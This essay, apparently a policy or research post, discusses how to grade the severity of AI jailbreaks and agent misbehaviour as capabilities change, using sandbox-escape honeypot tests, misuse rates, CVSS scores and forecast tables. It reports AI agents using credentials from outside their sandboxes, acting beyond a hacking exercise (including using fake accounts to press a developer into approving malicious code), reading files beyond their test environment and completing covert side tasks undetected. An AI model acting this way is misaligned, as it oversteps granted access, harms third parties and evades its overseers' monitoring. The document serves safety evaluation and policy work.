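Greater capability may also make damage records less complete. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The records also can't include harm that requires capabilities no model has yet.

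### How capability moves each grade

CJS measures a jailbreak by what it adds to the attacker baseline, so a jailbreak becomes less serious as freely available tools improve and more serious as the model behind the safeguard improves. In an invented example, the guarded model can exploit 150 flaws in a fixed set and the best free tool can exploit 10, so a jailbreak adds 140. A year later the free tool can exploit 140, and the same jailbreak adds only 10. But if the developer has meanwhile put a model that can exploit 400 behind the safeguard, the jailbreak adds 260, more than it did originally.

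Something like this fall in severity has already happened. In June, Amazon's researchers had to bypass Fable 5's safeguards to get it to identify software vulnerabilities. From September, according to the system card, Fable 5.1 would look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer. A jailbreak that unlocked only that ability would now add nothing, though Fable still blocks exploit writing.

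Comparison with the baseline does not make a behavioural flaw less severe in this way. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital suffers the same harm even if a rival company's agent could have deleted them too. The damage grows with the agent's capabilities and the access its owner gives it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, argue that escapes matter more as models improve, since better models are better at finding ways out and can do more damage once outside. Greater capability can also prevent some harm. The trading agent in OWASP's scenario misread an instruction, and a more capable agent would presumably misread fewer.

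So the same news can move the two grades in opposite directions. Suppose a freely downloadable model learns to break out of the usual sandboxes, which limit the files and networks an agent can reach. A jailbreak that unlocks the same skill in a guarded model then drops towards CJS-0, while any agent that runs on the free model and tends to take passwords becomes more dangerous. A single scale for both kinds of flaw would have to go down and up at once, which is a good reason to keep two.

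### An agent that uses credentials from outside its sandbox

Anthropic has measured one tendency well enough to try several ways of grading it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe its Siren test, which gives a model routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a set of credentials or an imitation internet service. The instructions may mention urgency or tell the model to search for something, but they never ask or permit it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the faulty one to prevent real harm, and the models run without the protections that ship with Anthropic's products.

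According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives lower figures for misuse, 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the latest models. The figures probably differ because Anthropic counts three things separately: reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without good authority. The 25.8% is for use without good authority, and the 39% is probably for all use. The latest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they mostly stopped using what they found.

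Part of the remedy is easy to apply. 杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the model was told what kind of sandbox it was in, what the limits were, and to stop and report when it lacked permission. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and "auto mode", which checks each action before it runs. With all of these in place, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has not fully worked out why the newer models do better without such help, although it thinks training on boundaries contributed. It also cautions that the rates apply to the test and do not measure the chance of an escape in real use.

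**Damage so far.** Siren itself caused no damage. If the grade covers only agents on routine work, the agent that borrowed a colleague's access token did no harm either, and the flaw gets a zero. If it also covers hacking exercises, the record is worse. Besides the four incidents, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code. A grade based on damage therefore depends on which cases count as part of the flaw. The grade rose in July and August, some time after the events, because people read old transcripts.

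A scorer can rate the hole in the sandbox with CVSS in the ordinary way. The agent works on the machine (Local), the escape is easy, and it needs an ordinary account and no help from a user. Scope is Changed because the damage crosses into a system under separate control. If the only loss is the confidentiality of the credentials, the version 3.1 score is 6.5, a medium. If the scorer counts everything the credentials open and rates the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability all High, the score is 8.8, near the top of the high band. FIRST's guidance on stolen administrator passwords supports either score, depending on whether the agent can plainly log in with the credentials.

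Whichever score is right, it is the same for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. CVSS assumes an attacker who knows about the hole and uses it, so rates of 39% and 3.1% both count as certainty. The score also wouldn't rise if a more skilled model did more with the same password. That is fine for someone who maintains the sandbox, because the hole needs closing whichever model is inside, but a developer can't use the score to judge whether the new model is safer.

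### Severity at stated levels of skill and access

The third method grades the same behaviour at several levels of skill and access instead of giving it a single score. The severities below are illustrative, but most of the levels are close to a real case.

| Level | What the agent can do | What taking credentials could cause | Severity | Closest public case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined | Use what it finds on its own development machine | A change made under the wrong name, easy to reverse | Low | Opus 4.6 used someone else's token to submit code |
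| Networked | Log in to other systems and move from one to the next | Private data exposed, days of repair | Medium | Mythos 5 used a security company's credentials to get further into its systems |
| Production | Exploit unknown flaws and reach systems that customers depend on | Services down, customers' data lost or altered | High | OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production systems |
| Hidden | Do all this in many places while avoiding monitoring | Damage that nobody notices in time to stop | Critical | None known |

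An organisation looks up the level that fits its own agents. If it keeps them on an isolated test machine, the level is low. If it gives the same model production passwords, the level is high, and the organisation can lower it by taking the passwords back. This addresses Resilient Cyber's complaint that CJS ignores where a company deploys the model.

The levels need tests, or people will argue about which one applies. For the production level, a developer could name a score on an exploit benchmark with the usual defences switched on. For the hidden level, it could name a result on tests of covert side tasks, like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1. The rate of misuse, which CVSS leaves out, goes beside the severity as a separate entry. For Mythos 5.2 in a company network, the full entry would be "medium, 3.1% in Siren".

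The table also shows that this flaw does not depend on a distant capability, since models in tests had reached three of the four levels by the summer of 2026. Harm from routine work has stayed low because few owners give agents unsupervised production access and the newest models seldom use what they find.

### An expected grade for December 2027

The table doesn't show which level a team should plan for. If removing the flaw takes a year of training, testing and replacement, a grade for today's conditions will be out of date by the time the fix arrives. Mosca's inequality similarly counts the years needed to replace encryption. A team can account for this delay with a dated expected grade, which it calculates by choosing a future date, giving each level a probability at that date, and averaging the harm using those probabilities.

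The average needs quantities, because averaging ratings of low, medium and high would repeat the mistake that Spring and colleagues found in CVSS. Suppose one unauthorised use of credentials costs $1,000 at the confined level, $100,000 at the networked level, $5 million at the production level and $500 million at the hidden level. These costs, and all the probabilities in the next table, are invented for illustration. The misuse rate for June 2026 is Siren's 39% for Mythos 5. The rate for December 2027 is 3.1%, assuming later models do no worse than Mythos 5.2. The last column multiplies the cost of one use by the misuse rate, giving the expected cost each time an agent meets a temptation like Siren's.

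| Scenario | Confined | Networked | Production | Hidden | Cost of one use | Cost per temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% | $276,000 | $108,000 |
| December 2027, middle | 30% | 45% | 24% | 1% | $6.2 million | $194,000 |
| December 2027, hopeful | 30% | 45% | 24.9% | 0.1% | $1.8 million | $55,000 |
| December 2027, worried | 30% | 45% | 20% | 5% | $26 million | $807,000 |

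In the middle scenario, the model misuses credentials about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5 did, but each misuse costs over twenty times as much, so the expected cost almost doubles. In the hopeful scenario, the expected cost halves. The scenarios differ only in the probability of the hidden level, which is 1% in the middle scenario and 0.1% in the hopeful one, and nobody can tell those apart in advance. The 1% chance accounts for about 80% of the middle scenario's expected cost per use. A tenfold error in the $500 million figure would change the expected cost nearly as much.

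The result is also sensitive to the measured rates. With Siren's stricter rates, 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the latest models, the middle scenario ranges from a fall of nearly half to a rise of 40%. The table also leaves out that agents in 2027 will probably do more work and so encounter more temptations.

An expected grade this unstable shouldn't go on a public scale as a number, but estimating it still helps show what matters. Here the grade depends almost entirely on whether agents will be able to act widely without anyone noticing, so a team with a limited budget would learn more from tests of monitoring than from a more exact count of stolen passwords. The team might also decide to keep agents away from production passwords until it has the results, which helps in all three scenarios.

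The forecast can at least be checked publicly, because by December 2027 people will know roughly which level describes the agents around them. EPSS forecasts are easier to evaluate, since the system makes hundreds of thousands of them a day and its builders can check them after a month. Nobody can learn much about a forecaster's skill from a single forecast about one flaw, so a developer would need to publish many before anyone could judge its record.

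### Records and severity levels for AI flaws

Some proposals for recording AI flaws already allow for grades that change. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes an AI counterpart to the NVD in which each record has fifteen fields. Most are familiar from CVE records, such as an identifier, a description, the maker and the current status. Others are better suited to AI, including one for details of the model, such as its training data, and one for the root cause, which might be the data rather than the code.

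They also argue that fixed CVSS scores work poorly for AI, because systems that learn from new data change after scoring, and because bad decisions may do harm without loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They propose "dynamic scoring", in which automated tools check a flaw's behaviour periodically and update the score after a significant change. They acknowledge that somebody has to decide how often to rescore, that constant changes make the scores hard to manage, and that continuous checks use computing power.

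Fazelnia and colleagues' approach would catch a change in the flaw, but not necessarily a change in the world around it. Their sample record gives 9.0 out of 10 to an attack that works out whether a particular item was in a model's training data, because the attack exposes confidential information, is moderately easy to exploit and affects many applications. The record includes the report's date and the access an attacker needs, but it has no field for developments that would change the score, so a reader five years later would find it hard to tell whether the 9.0 was out of date.

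In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose standard reports for AI flaws, which would make flaws easier for outsiders to submit and for developers to reproduce and sort. They also want disclosure programmes with a wide scope, legal protection for the researchers who use them, and shared channels that pass a report to every developer it affects. They use "flaw" more broadly than "vulnerability", so the term covers behaviour that involves no attacker. A standard report would also be a natural place to record a conditional grade. It would need to include the model version, the number of trials and failures, the tools and access the model had, the capability the grade assumes, and the event that should prompt regrading.

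For misbehaviour by the model itself, no developer seems to have published a scale with defined levels like the one Anthropic drafted for jailbreaks. Existing verdicts are given in words. Anthropic called one event, Mythos 5.1's reading of files outside its test environment, "low severity". It separately grades the overall risk that a model's misalignment leads to catastrophe. For Mythos 5 that grade was "very low", and the change log of the model's safety report records a correction on 25 June because the summary had wrongly said "low". By September the grade for Mythos 5.1 was "low". Anthropic attributed the rise to its greater uncertainty after the disclosures about hacking tests.

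In practice, that grade is tied to a date, and it is fairly transparent because it went up for a stated reason. The reason was new evidence about how existing models had behaved, and the wording doesn't give the conditions under which the grade would rise again. The August risk report has some of the needed structure. It breaks the overall grade into claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that safeguards would probably contain a severe failure inside the company. A reader who doubts one claim can see what depends on it. A severity level for a single incident could work the same way. For example, a "low" rating could be accompanied by the assumption that the model could only read files.

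### Whether to grade future capability at all

There is a good case for grading a flaw only by what present models can do. Nobody knows what models will be able to do in two years, and the December 2027 example shows how much a small change in a guess can matter. A scorer who could assume any capability would also soon rate every flaw critical.

Even grading present capability depends on contestable judgement calls. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the models' safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's risk assessments a "function of vibes". In an exercise on biological risk, graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz objects that nobody has said what higher number would have crossed the company's threshold. He agrees with most of the company's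 decisions, including the one in this case, but doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. If experts can't state a threshold for a model they can already test, grades for models that don't exist yet seem even less reliable.

A less familiar objection is that the flaw may be gone by the time the capability arrives. Heartbleed would have stayed in unpatched copies of OpenSSL forever. Mythos 5 was five months old when Mythos 5.2 replaced it with a far lower rate of misuse, and no company will run its agents on Mythos 5 in 2028. Grading Mythos 5's habits against 2028 skills therefore means grading a combination that will probably never exist. This objection seems right about single models, but it is weaker against a safeguard that a developer carries over from one model to the next, or a training method that may produce the same tendency again. A future grade makes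 more sense for those than for one model's measured rate. Anthropic now runs Siren on each new Claude model before release, so it would show whether the tendency had come back.

Grades based on future capability can also be abused. A government could take a model off the market because of what some successor might do, and a developer could use lenient assumptions when grading its own flaws.

A conditional grade makes no forecast. "High if the agent can exploit unknown flaws and has production access" can be true whether or not any agent ever meets those conditions. Similarly, the statement that a collision takes 2^63 computations was true in both 2005 and 2017, though the number of people who could afford them changed. The guesswork moves to a separate question, which level applies now, and people can test that. If Anthropic and the government had had a table of such grades in June, they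 might have agreed that a jailbreak limited to known bugs was trivial and that one extending to new exploits on defended systems was critical. They would still have disagreed about which one Amazon had found, but an outside tester could have helped settle that within days.

Stating the assumption also makes abuse easier to spot. If a developer rates its flaw "low, assuming no network access" while selling agents with network access, readers can see that the rating doesn't fit the product, which they couldn't tell from "low" alone.

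People may ignore the conditions attached to a conditional grade, just as most CVSS users never adjust the Base score to their own circumstances. If a table lists four severities, journalists will probably quote the worst and the developer's press office the mildest. CISA reduced this problem by answering most of its questions centrally, and someone could do the same for AI flaws by publishing, with a date, the capability level that current models have reached.

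Somebody would have to check a model's capability level often. Anthropic has warned that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so a model could skip a level between releases, and the table would not predict the jump. The table helps only if someone runs the tests that define each level before a new model gets access to anything, and if whoever grants that access has read the results.
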